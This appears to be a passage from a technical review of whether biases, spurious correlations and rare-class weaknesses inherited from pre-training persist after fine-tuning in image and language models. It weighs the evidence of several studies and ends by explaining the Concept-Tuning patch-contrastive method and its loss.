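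- Correlation level, which is the share of women among the images with the attribute. The stronger the link with gender in the fine-tuning data, the more the gender network's bias carried over (an effect of 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 3.85).
- Salience, which is how easily a network learns gender compared with the attribute. Wang and Russakovsky measured it by training on faces where the two always coincided and then testing on faces where they didn't. Eyeglasses are easy to learn and a slightly open mouth is hard. The harder the attribute was relative to gender, the more bias carried over (1.30, with an interval from 0.27 to 2.34).

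The intervals are wide, but both effects are consistent with gradient starvation, with gender as the strong feature and a faint feature such as eyebags as the starved one.

The number of fine-tuning images also mattered. Wang and Russakovsky varied it from 16 to the full training set of about 130,000. For earrings, the gender network was no more biased than the control once it had about 512 images. For eyebags, this took about 4,096. A network trained from scratch was less biased than both, but also less accurate until it had the full training set. Someone with only a thousand images would have to choose between a fairer network and a more accurate one, unless they changed the data.

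More fine-tuning data did not always help. In a separate test, they pre-trained a gender network and a control on another dataset, then fine-tuned both on the half of COCO where objects were most closely tied to gender. The gap between the two networks grew when they increased the fine-tuning set from 1,000 images to 10,000. They suggest that the data were so skewed that the gender network kept benefiting from the gender shortcut.

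### Why the two papers disagree

Salman and colleagues concluded that pre-training biases tend to persist after fine-tuning, sometimes even when the target data are free of them. Wang and Russakovsky concluded that the right fine-tuning data can overwrite much of the bias. They think the conclusions probably differ because they trained every layer, whereas Salman and colleagues froze layers.

This explains the yellow square result well, since randomly placed squares in the target data left some bias under linear probing and none under full fine-tuning. But it doesn't explain the face results, where gender bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced images, more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed even for eyebags.

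The source tasks may account for part of the remaining disagreement. In Salman and colleagues' experiment, the network learned to predict age from gender and then had to predict age again. Its features had probably combined gender with signs of age such as wrinkles, and because these features were still useful for the new task, fine-tuning would tend to keep them. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognise gender but had not learned to use it to detect earrings or eyebags, so fine-tuning had no such link to undo.

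The two papers also use different thresholds for transfer. Salman and colleagues count any extra sensitivity to gender compared with a balanced source. Wang and Russakovsky count an attribute only if the gender network was more biased on it than the most biased of three controls, so their count could miss a small inherited effect that Salman and colleagues would include.

Differences in architecture may also explain some of the disagreement. Wang and Russakovsky used only ResNet-50 and cite Salman and colleagues' tests as a reason to expect similar results with other architectures. But in those tests, ResNet-18, the network used in the age experiment, was the least robust under full fine-tuning. Repeating the age experiment with ResNet-50 and several sizes of target dataset would show how much of the disagreement comes from the architecture.

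### Changing the mix of the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky's remedy is to make the correlation weaker in the fine-tuning data than in the data where the model will be used. In their main example, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags, both in the test data and at first in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned MoCo, a network pre-trained without labels, on 1,024 images. Then they raised that share in the fine-tuning data to 30% and 40%, by swapping in new images or giving more weight to some existing ones.

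| Women among people with eyebags | New images: AUC | New images: bias | Reweighting: AUC | Reweighting: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as test data) | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random face with eyebags than to a random face without them, so guessing would score 0.5. The bias is the difference in false positive rates, and it is negative when the rate is higher for men. Moving from 20% to 30% with new images cut the bias by about 40% without lowering AUC. Reweighting was less effective, but it doesn't require new images. With only 128 images, reducing the bias took larger changes.

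Wang and Russakovsky found a similar effect for chairs in COCO, which they set to appear mostly with men. When they raised the share of women from 20% to 40%, a network pre-trained on pictures of places kept its AUC of 0.84, and its bias shrank from −0.024 to −0.002.

These gains are useful, but they don't measure how much inherited bias the new mix removed. At 20% women, the fine-tuning data also link eyebags to men, so they account for some of the original −0.46. The remedy also requires knowing which correlation to look for and having labels for it. Someone who downloads a network without knowing that yellow circles skew its predictions would not think to add yellow circles to the data.

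Wang and Russakovsky applied the same approach to underrepresentation. They combined two attributes into one class, for example blond and brown hair into "light hair", and pre-trained a network on only one of them. After fine-tuning on 128 images, the network's AUC on the missing attribute was 0.124 lower than that of a network pre-trained on that attribute. With 1,024 images, the gap was 0.036. Raising the missing attribute's share of the positive examples from 10% to 30% closed the gap for 6 of 12 pairs of attributes with 128 images, and for 8 of 12 with 1,024.

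They also tested Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from many countries and income levels. ImageNet's pictures come mostly from richer countries. With 128 fine-tuning images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a network pre-trained on ImageNet had the right object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a network pre-trained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse dataset. Doubling the Dollar Street share to 20% raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. A few better fine-tuning images can therefore help more than better pre-training, but the effect of pre-training may remain, since the GeoDE network would presumably have improved too.

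### Useful features with too little weight

A network can rely on a misleading feature and still have learned a feature that predicts the right answer well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this mainly on correlations in the fine-tuning data. Most of their evidence therefore concerns how networks store such features rather than whether they inherit them from pre-training.

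One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of CUB birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so a network can classify most of them from the background alone. They fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on this dataset, and it scored 73.8% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. A network trained without any mismatched backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94% with the same change. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the background, when present, influenced their predictions more than the bird did.

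The proposed remedy, deep feature reweighting, replaces the output layer with one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The rest of the network stays frozen. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. For hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are rare, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points in both cases, because the shortcut had worked for most images.

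Kirichenko and colleagues also applied the method to biases that networks acquire from ImageNet itself, which is closer to the case of a fine-tuned model inheriting a spurious correlation. Classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture, so they usually label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Retraining the output layer of such a network on ImageNet pictures with scrambled textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Retraining on a mixture of ordinary and scrambled pictures raised the share to 30.6% and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Training the whole network from scratch on scrambled pictures gave a share of 81.4%, so reweighting the existing features removed only a small part of the texture bias. The method worked better for backgrounds. Retraining the output layer on images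 with randomly swapped backgrounds significantly improved accuracy on such images.

The method works only if the network has learned a good feature to reweight. In one artificial dataset, a handwritten digit in the top half of each picture always matched the label, and the bottom half showed a car or a truck. The digit was so easy to learn that a new output layer could not recover the vehicle well from the network's features, though it could when the digit matched the label in only 99% of the pictures. Medical images may be harder too. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

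Small target datasets are a further problem. Wang and Russakovsky point out that Kirichenko and colleagues used all of CelebA's training images in the comparable experiments, while they themselves fine-tuned on sets of 128 or 1,024 images. A network fine-tuned on so few images may not have learned the right feature well enough for a new output layer to use it.

### Associations inside the network

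Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) looked at the features directly in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, comparing how networks represent pictures of men, women and objects. For each network, they calculated a score that is positive when the representations follow the stereotyped pattern, with surfboards closer to men and fashion items closer to women than the other way round. They did the same with cars in place of surfboards. The fine-tuning data were Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs.

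| Network | Surfboard and fashion: before | After | Car and fashion: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| BiT (ResNet-50, larger ImageNet) | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| CLIP (400 million web images) | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| SimCLR (no labels) | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| MoCo (no labels) | 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

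BiT and CLIP had the strongest associations both before and after fine-tuning. But the car association also grew in ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and SimCLR, which had started with weak associations, so fine-tuning can add stereotypes as well as preserve them. The surfboard association vanished or reversed in four of the six networks.

Ranjit and colleagues also ranked pairs of categories by similarity and measured how closely the rankings before and after fine-tuning matched, with 1 meaning an identical order. For pairs that involve gender, the scores after fine-tuning on COCO were 0.87 for ResNet-50 and CLIP, 0.82 for SimCLR and 0.80 for BiT, but only 0.37 for MoCo and 0.07 for ResNet-18. Most scores were lower on Open Images, which is much larger. The researchers conclude that networks trained with labels on large datasets retain their biases more than those trained without labels, though they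 acknowledge that SimCLR doesn't fit this well.

These scores are weak evidence about spurious correlations. Judging by the reported p-values, each score is based on only about 9 to 12 pairs. A ranking can stay the same while every association shrinks. Some similarities should persist because a picture of a man with a car looks like a picture of a car, so a network trained from scratch might produce much the same ranking. The scores also don't show whether any prediction changed.

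*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026), an October preprint, has similar problems. Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses "attention heads" to select which patches to draw information from. Their network had 144 heads across twelve layers and was pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet. On chest X-rays, one head in the eighth layer often focused on text that the hospital had stamped in the corner. They counted an X-ray as affected if this head gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre of the image, and 123 of 200 X-rays met that threshold.

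They then fine-tuned the network on 200 X-rays in two ways. When they trained only the last two layers and the classifier, 122 of the 123 stayed affected. When they trained every layer, 121 stayed affected, and the total rose from 123 to 125. The average ratio of corner attention to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2.

The first result was close to inevitable. The head is in layer 8 and training changed only layers 11 and 12, so it could not have affected where the head attends. The second is a fairer test, but training on 200 images with a small learning rate would probably not change much either.

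More importantly, the target data contained the same correlation. Muhumuza and Kalenzi explain that the stamped text correlates with how common the disease is at each institution, so reading it remains useful during fine-tuning. A network without pre-training might have learned to read the text as well. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the shortcut was inherited from pre-training or was learned or reinforced during fine-tuning. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest fine-tuning on matched sets of X-rays with and without the text.

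It is also unclear whether the head affects the diagnosis. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched it off in a network fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays, 4.9% of the predictions changed on affected X-rays and 5.2% on the others. Switching off three suspicious heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They take this to mean that other parts of the network carry the same information, but it could equally mean that the network makes little use of the text. They also erased the text from the X-rays but measured the effect on attention, when measuring the effect on the diagnoses would have been a more direct test.

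### Language models

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) found much less inheritance in language models than the image experiments might suggest. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 model that is small by current standards, on two tasks with known biases. The first was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography, using over 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations. The fine-tuned model recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography originally used "he" as when it used "she", even though the researchers had removed the pronouns. The second was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In this task, models can flag harmless comments as toxic because they mention groups such as gay people.

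If these biases came from pre-training, changing the pre-trained model should change them. Steed and colleagues tried adding random noise to RoBERTa's word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word), removing gender associations from the embeddings with an existing debiasing method, and skipping pre-training. The occupation biases after fine-tuning were nearly the same each time. Debiasing weakened the gender associations in the pre-trained model, but the surgeon gap stayed at 1.3. For toxic comments, adding noise or skipping pre-training modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases.

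The model trained from scratch was less accurate on occupations than the pre-trained one (80.4% against 86.3%) but had the same disparities, so the biographies alone were enough to produce them. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of correct answers for women to those for men. A large change in the pre-trained model's own association went with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

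This doesn't rule out inheritance in other settings. The biographies contain many of the same stereotypes as RoBERTa's pre-training text, so an inherited bias and a newly learned one would look alike. The dataset also had hundreds of thousands of biographies, far more than the 4,096 faces after which Wang and Russakovsky's networks converged. A test with a few hundred biographies in which occupation was uncorrelated with gender would be closer to Salman and colleagues' experiments.

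Pre-training did matter in one respect, since changing the fine-tuning data sometimes reduced bias, but only in models without pre-training. When Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies so that each occupation had as many women as men, which resembles Wang and Russakovsky's remedy, the pre-trained model's biases hardly changed. They note that resampling alters how often words occur together but not the sentences around them. A pre-trained model may be better at picking up the remaining hints of gender in those sentences, though they did not test this directly.

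Intervening before fine-tuning can still work, depending on the method. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes two rounds of fine-tuning. The first trains the language model on one or more tasks with an added objective that penalises bias. The second replaces the classification layer and fine-tunes the whole model on a new task, with no further attempt to reduce bias. In experiments on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and working out whom a pronoun refers to, the researchers found that the first round can reduce bias in the final model. Debiasing RoBERTa's embeddings had no such effect in Steed and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it left the later layers unchanged.

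## Do features that were rare in pre-training stay weak after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuned models seem to remain less accurate on classes that were rare in pre-training, at least when most of the network stays frozen. There is much less evidence about rare features within a class, such as the colour of a bird's throat. That evidence is mainly one blurred photograph and a count of errors that chance could largely explain.

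### A bird with only its neck and tail visible

Yang and colleagues blurred everything in a bird photograph except two patches showing the neck and the tail, then searched for the five images with the most similar features. The bird has a dark neck, so a network with a good feature for necks should find other birds with dark necks. The network pre-trained on ImageNet found birds with colourful necks. After fine-tuning on CUB, it still found birds whose necks did not match, which suggests that fine-tuning had not fixed the feature.

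They also tested three classifiers on the blurred photograph. Only the network trained from scratch identified the species correctly. The linear probe and the fully fine-tuned network misidentified it.

This fits their account of rare features well, but like the bird feeder test, it rests on a single, heavily blurred photograph. The search also compares all the features at once, so strong responses to the blur or to the bird's outline could mask a useful neck feature. A more direct test would be to train a linear classifier to predict throat colour from the network's features, before and after fine-tuning. CUB includes labels for throat colour, so this test could cover thousands of photographs.

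Heat maps of where each network responded most strongly add a little support. On an unblurred photograph that only the from-scratch network classified correctly, that network responded most strongly to the bird's feet and the fine-tuned one to its body. But a heat map doesn't show whether the fine-tuned network had a poor feature for feet or had a good one and didn't use it.

### Are 178 photographs more than chance?

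Per-example negative transfer on CUB was 3.08%, meaning that the fine-tuned network misclassified about 178 of the 5,794 test photographs that the from-scratch network got right. The fine-tuned network was 78.01% accurate, so it made about 1,270 errors, and the from-scratch network classified roughly one in seven of those photographs correctly.

Whether 178 is a lot depends on how often two networks disagree when pre-training can't be the reason. Similar disagreements occur when engineers replace an old model with a better one and the new model makes mistakes that the old one didn't. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these mistakes negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of test images that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong. The 3.08% is this rate if the from-scratch network counts as the old model. Researchers are still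 looking for ways to reduce negative flips, as in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

Yan and colleagues measured the rate for several pairs of networks:

| Old network | New network | Error of new network | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Same, different initial weights | 21.7% | 5.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Same, trained again | 30.3% | 6.4% |
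| Fine-tuned on iNaturalist | Same, fine-tuned again | 41.1% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 4.9% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 3% |

(The 5.2% is half of the 10.4% of images on which the two networks differed, on the assumption that gains and losses were equal.)

The two ResNet-152 networks differed only in their initial weights and were about as accurate as the fine-tuned CUB network, but they had more negative flips than CUB's 3.08%. The AlexNet comparison is perhaps closer to the CUB one, because it also pairs a much weaker network with a stronger one. Its negative flip rate is almost the same as CUB's, although neither of its networks was pre-trained.

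iNaturalist is a large collection of wildlife photographs, and both networks in the iNaturalist pair started from the same ImageNet weights. The second network got wrong 7.8% of the images that the first got right. A flaw inherited from ImageNet would affect both networks, so it can't easily explain these differences. The differences are also hard to reconcile with Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that two networks fine-tuned from the same weights make very similar mistakes, though their data and measure were different.

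Raw rates are difficult to compare because an accurate old model has more right answers to lose and an inaccurate new one has more errors to make. Yan and colleagues therefore divide the rate by what it would be if the two models' errors were independent:

relative rate = negative flip rate / (accuracy of old model × error of new model).

The relative rate is about 31% for each of the three pairs that differ only in the training run. Calculating it for CUB requires the accuracy of the from-scratch network, which Yang and colleagues don't report. If that accuracy was 60%, independent errors would give a rate of 13.2%, and 3.08% is only 23% of that, lower than for two runs of the same network. If it was 30%, independent errors would give 6.6%, and the relative rate would be 47%, clearly higher than for two runs. The relative rate would be 31% at a from-scratch accuracy of about 45%.

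Even a relative rate of 47% would show only that different photographs are difficult for the two networks. Yang and colleagues' account predicts this, but many other accounts would too, and the count doesn't show which features were responsible.

The missing from-scratch accuracy would also let us calculate the share of photographs that only the fine-tuned network gets right. That share is 81.09% (78.01% plus 3.08%) minus the from-scratch accuracy. If the from-scratch accuracy were 60%, only the fine-tuned network would be right on about 21% of the photographs, and only the from-scratch network on about 3%.

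Yang and colleagues averaged their results over three trials. This makes the 3.08% more precise but doesn't remove the chance disagreements, since every trial has its own. Averaging the outputs of many networks before counting would remove most of them. When Yan and colleagues compared one ensemble of 16 ResNet-18 networks with another ensemble of 16, the negative flip rate fell from 6.4% to 1.7%, and it kept falling as they added networks. If an ensemble of from-scratch CUB networks still beat an ensemble of fine-tuned ones on 3% of the photographs, chance would be a much less plausible explanation.

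A fall in the count is also weak evidence that rare features have improved. Bi-tuning, a method that adds a loss to pull images of the same class together, reduced the count to 2.74%, and Concept-Tuning reduced it to 2.27%. But Bi-tuning also reduced the total error from 21.99% to 17.07%, so there were fewer errors of every kind, and the count fell proportionally less than the total.

Flips can become rarer when the new model is more like the old one but no more accurate. Yan and colleagues trained a new ResNet-18 to imitate the old one's outputs, especially on images that the old one had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%.

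### Rare classes in web data

Most other research on rarity in pre-training concerns rare classes rather than rare features. The tropical kingbird is a rare class in web data, but many of its features, such as wings and a beak, are common. Rare classes and rare features are probably related, because a network that seldom has to identify tropical kingbirds gets little training on the features that distinguish them. But a study of classes can't confirm that link unless it also examines features.

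In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how a concept's frequency in pre-training affects accuracy. They use "concept" for whole objects, scenes and activities, such as a species or brushing teeth, rather than for parts like necks. They counted how often each of 4,029 concepts appeared in pre-training datasets of up to 400 million image–text pairs. A pair counted only if the concept appeared in the caption and an automatic tagger detected it in the image.

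They then tested CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. These models can classify an image without fine-tuning, by picking the best match from a set of captions, one for each class, such as "a photo of a tropical kingbird". This is called zero-shot classification. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its frequency. For instance, if increasing from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 10 points, gaining another 10 requires increasing from 1,000 to 10,000.

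Common concepts might also have had more training images that closely resembled the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues analysed a model trained on a set of 200 million images with the 50 million most similar to the test images removed. Accuracy dropped a lot, but the relationship with frequency remained. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

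More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets, and mostly the same concepts were rare in each. Switching to another model trained on web images may therefore not help much. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 test images of 290 of the rarest concepts, including wormsnakes and eggnog, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. All the models did worse on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Some of the drop could be because these concepts are harder to tell apart, and the gap narrowed among the larger models. The researchers cite concurrent work by Parashar and colleagues (2024), on rare concepts in another web dataset, as support.

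These classification results are all zero-shot, so they describe the model before fine-tuning. Accuracy can be much higher afterwards. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports zero-shot accuracies of about 4% for CLIP on an iNaturalist dataset of 8,142 species. LIFT, a method that adapts models such as CLIP by training small additions to them, reached 79.1% on the same dataset. CLIP may already have had most of the features needed to recognise a species without having linked them to its name. Low zero-shot accuracy on a class is therefore poor evidence that the class's features are weak.

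### Does class rarity still matter after fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues examined whether imbalance from pre-training remains after fine-tuning. They call unequal class frequencies in the fine-tuning data "data imbalance" and the inequality a model inherits from its pre-training data "parameter imbalance". They studied the original CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, which have the same design but different pre-training data.

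The original CLIP's pre-training data are not public, so class frequencies were estimated from the model's own outputs with an existing method. The method uses labelled validation images to search for the class frequencies q that give the lowest average error when log q is subtracted from the model's scores. Suppose CLIP has to sort equal numbers of kitchens and pantries, and its odds for "kitchen" are consistently three times too high. The best correction is then q = 75% for kitchens and 25% for pantries, so the method treats kitchens as three times as common as pantries in pre-training.

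By this estimate, the most common of 365 types of scene was 57.5 times as frequent as the rarest for CLIP, 63.3 times for OpenCLIP and 60.2 times for MetaCLIP. Chen and colleagues put the top 30% of classes in a common group, the next 30% in a medium group and the remaining 40% in a rare group. They then fine-tuned the models on Places365-LT, a dataset of scenes with between 5 and 4,980 training images per class, and on a similarly uneven version of ImageNet. The test sets had equal numbers of images per class. The results for CLIP were:

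| Dataset | Stage | Common in pre-training | Medium | Rare in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365-LT | Zero-shot | 61.3% | 39.7% | 22.6% |
| Places365-LT | Fine-tuned | 67.7% | 49.6% | 37.2% |
| ImageNet-LT | Zero-shot | 83.6% | 70.4% | 53.8% |
| ImageNet-LT | Fine-tuned | 88.1% | 77.9% | 65.3% |

(The zero-shot figures include a correction for the estimated pre-training frequencies, and the fine-tuned ones a correction for the frequencies in the fine-tuning data.)

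Fine-tuning helped the rare classes most, but it reduced the gap between common and rare classes only from 39 to 31 points on Places365-LT and from 30 to 23 points on ImageNet-LT.

Chen and colleagues also compare pairs of models, rather than groups of classes, and report much smaller gaps of 10 to 12 points before fine-tuning and 3 to 4 points after it. For each class in Places365-LT, they take the absolute difference in accuracy between two models, such as CLIP and OpenCLIP, then average over all classes. The result suggests that different pre-training data give models different strengths and that fine-tuning removes most of the difference. Part of the remaining 3 to 4 points could be chance, since two fine-tuning runs from the same model would also differ somewhat on each class.

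The gap between common and rare classes has a different weakness. The method infers that a class was rare because the model gives it low scores, but a model also tends to make more errors on classes it gives low scores, so the grouping is partly circular. Some classes may have low scores because they are hard to recognise or have ambiguous names, even if the pre-training data contained many pictures of them.

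As a control, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet-LT and sorted the classes by the same estimated frequencies. Its accuracy did not decline towards the classes estimated to be rare, so these classes are probably not just harder for every network. The control doesn't cover Places365-LT, where the gap was larger. OpenCLIP's pre-training data are public, so one could also check its estimated frequencies against counts like those of Udandarao and colleagues.

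Accuracy was lowest for classes that were rare in both the pre-training and the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues made several versions of the scene dataset to test whether more fine-tuning images could compensate for rarity in pre-training. Average accuracy was 50.8% when the classes most common in pre-training had the most fine-tuning images, and 51.2% when the rarest classes had the most. The researchers take this as a sign that extra images can reduce parameter imbalance, but a difference of 0.4 points is very small. With equal numbers of images per class, accuracy was 53.6%.

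### Why correcting the scores is not enough

Logit adjustment is a standard correction for data imbalance. A network trained on 1,000 pictures of one class and 10 of another will favour the common class. Logit adjustment corrects for this by subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from its score. In this example, the common class's score would drop by log 100, or about 4.6, relative to the rare class's. One can make the adjustment after training or build it into the loss.

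The correction works if a rare class has too few training images but the ones it has are typical of the class. It worked well for data imbalance on Places365-LT, where the corrected fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 50.4% on classes with more than 100 training images and 52.2% on those with fewer than 20. But the same model still had the 31-point gap between classes that were common in pre-training and those that were rare.

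Chen and colleagues then built the estimated pre-training frequencies into the loss as well. This changed accuracy on each of the three pre-training groups by no more than 0.02 points. They also corrected the fine-tuned model and the original CLIP separately and added their scores. On Places365-LT, overall accuracy rose from 51.6% to 52.0%, but accuracy on the classes rare in pre-training fell from 37.2% to 35.9%.

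This is probably because adjusting the scores can't supply a missing feature. Suppose two bird species differ only in throat colour, the network has no feature for it, and there are 100 photographs of each species. If we raise one species' score, the network labels more of that species' photographs correctly but mislabels about as many more of the other's. It therefore gets about 100 of the 200 right whatever the adjustment.

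To test the features without the classifier, Chen and colleagues gave each test image the label of the training images with the most similar features. On ImageNet-LT, this was right 71.25% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 71.36% with logit adjustment and 71.26% with the pre-training frequencies added. So the adjustments hardly changed the features, and most of logit adjustment's benefit came from a better classifier. Chen and colleagues broke these results down by the number of fine-tuning images but not by estimated pre-training frequency, so the test doesn't directly show that features for the inherited rare classes stayed poor.

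They froze the original weights of CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP and trained only small additions. They acknowledge that this may preserve the inherited imbalance along with the models' strengths. Full fine-tuning could strengthen a weak feature more directly, but they did not test whether it narrows the gap. Their remedy, which combines the three fine-tuned models, raised accuracy on the rare group by only about 1.3 to 1.5 points over logit adjustment.

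Chen and colleagues suggest how a rare class could lead to rare features. If a model has seen few dogs, it may learn to recognise them from the head alone and never develop a good feature for the body. In one example, the fine-tuned OpenCLIP focused on a dog's head and the fine-tuned MetaCLIP on its body, and OpenCLIP tended to be less confident when something hid the head. But this evidence comes from only a few pictures. A larger test could cover the head or the body in a few hundred photographs, from classes both common and rare in pre-training, to show whether models rely on fewer features for the rare ones.

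## How does Concept-Tuning strengthen rare features patch by patch?

Concept-Tuning crops small patches from each training photograph. It then trains the network to give matching patches similar representations when they come from the same class, and different ones when they come from different classes. A throat patch doesn't show the wing, so a strong wing feature can't make up for a weak throat feature. The method's weak point is its rule for choosing patches, which can select background as easily as a rare feature.

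### Learning by comparison

Contrastive learning trains a network by comparing examples. In its self-supervised form, two altered copies of one picture should get similar representations, and different pictures should get dissimilar ones. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) extended this to labelled data by treating all pictures of the same class as matches, or positives. For one picture a, called the anchor, *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives the loss as

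−(1/|P(a)|) Σₚ log [ exp(s(zₐ, zₚ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₐ, zⱼ)) ].

Here z is a picture's representation and s is a similarity score, usually the cosine similarity divided by a constant τ called the temperature. P(a) is the set of other pictures in the batch with the anchor's label, and p runs over that set. The index j runs over every picture in the batch except the anchor, so the denominator includes the positives.

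Supervised contrastive learning can produce better features than cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Jeong and Hero (2025), in *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and got 68.89% accuracy with the supervised contrastive loss and 64.71% with cross-entropy.

Yang and colleagues use both. Their base loss is

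L_f = L_CE + L_con,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy and L_con is a contrastive loss on whole images. They compute L_con on the classifier's output scores, one per class, so each CUB photograph becomes a list of 200 numbers.

A loss on whole images can be low even if the throat feature is poor. If we compare photographs by the wing and throat channels of the earlier example, the throat supplies only about 1% of the similarity. Photographs of the same species already match because of their wings, and *Supervised Contrastive Learning* shows that easy pairs contribute little to the gradient. *CLOOB* (Fürst, Rumetshofer and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in CLIP, whose training also compares whole images. The model focuses on one or a few features and neglects other relevant ones, which the paper calls "explaining away".

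When a crop shows only the throat, the model can't use the wing to lower the loss. If it represents the throats of two species almost identically, the loss stays high, and its gradient can improve the throat feature.

### The algorithm

For each training photograph, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Find the most confusing class y′, the wrong class with the highest score.
2. Subtract its classifier weights from those of the true class y. The result, u = W_y − W_y′, has one number per channel (2,048 in a ResNet-50).
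3. Take the 9 channels whose values in u are nearest zero.
4. For each of these channels, find where in the photograph it is most active, and crop a patch of 64 by 64 pixels there. The whole photograph is 224 by 224.
5. Run the 9 patches through the network to get 9 feature vectors.
6. Match these patches one-to-one with the patches of other photographs.
7. Pull matched patches of the same class together and push matched patches of different classes apart.

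The subtraction works because the final layer is linear, so the difference between the two classes' scores is the sum of each channel's activity times its value in u. Activity is never negative in these networks, and a channel whose value in u is near zero barely affects the choice between y and y′.

Here is an invented example with four channels:

| Channel | Weight for true species | Weight for confusing species | Difference |
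|---|---|---|---|
| Wing bar | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Throat | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Beak | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Twig | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

If the algorithm took two channels instead of nine, it would choose the twig (0.01) and the throat (−0.02), then crop one patch around each.

The matching in step 6 is necessary because the patches come in no particular order. Yang and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which is the least total work needed to turn one set of piles of earth into another. When both photographs have the same number of patches and every patch counts equally, computing it means finding the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose a second photograph has a throat patch and a leaf patch. Pairing throat with throat (distance 0.45) and twig with leaf (0.8) gives a total of 1.25. Pairing throat with leaf (1.3) and twig with throat (1.2) gives 2.5,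 so the first pairing is the match.

The algorithm also needs photographs to compare. Yang and colleagues train on CUB in batches of 48. In a random batch from 200 species, about four in five photographs would be the only one of their species. The algorithm therefore keeps a queue of patch vectors for each class, with 40 entries, or keys, by default.

The stored vectors come from a slowly updated copy of the network. If θ_q stands for the weights of the network in training and θ_k for those of the copy, each step sets

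θ_k ← 0.999 θ_k + 0.001 θ_q.

The copy lags by roughly 1,000 steps, which keeps vectors from different steps comparable because the network that produced them has barely changed. Gradients flow only through the current photograph's patches, not the stored ones.

### The loss in numbers

The rare-feature loss is

L_r = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/K⁺) Σⱼ log [ d(Fᵢʳ, Fⱼʳ) / Σₖ d(Fᵢʳ, Fₖʳ) ],

with

d(Fᵢʳ, Fⱼʳ) = exp( cos(Fᵢʳ, ξ*(Fᵢʳ)) / τ ).

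The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of training photographs in the average, and i is one of them.
- Fᵢʳ is the feature vector of patch r in photograph i.
- j runs over the K⁺ stored examples of the same class, and k over the K⁻ stored examples of other classes.
- ξ*(Fᵢʳ) is the patch of the other photograph that the matching pairs with patch r.
- cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
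- τ is the temperature, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.07.

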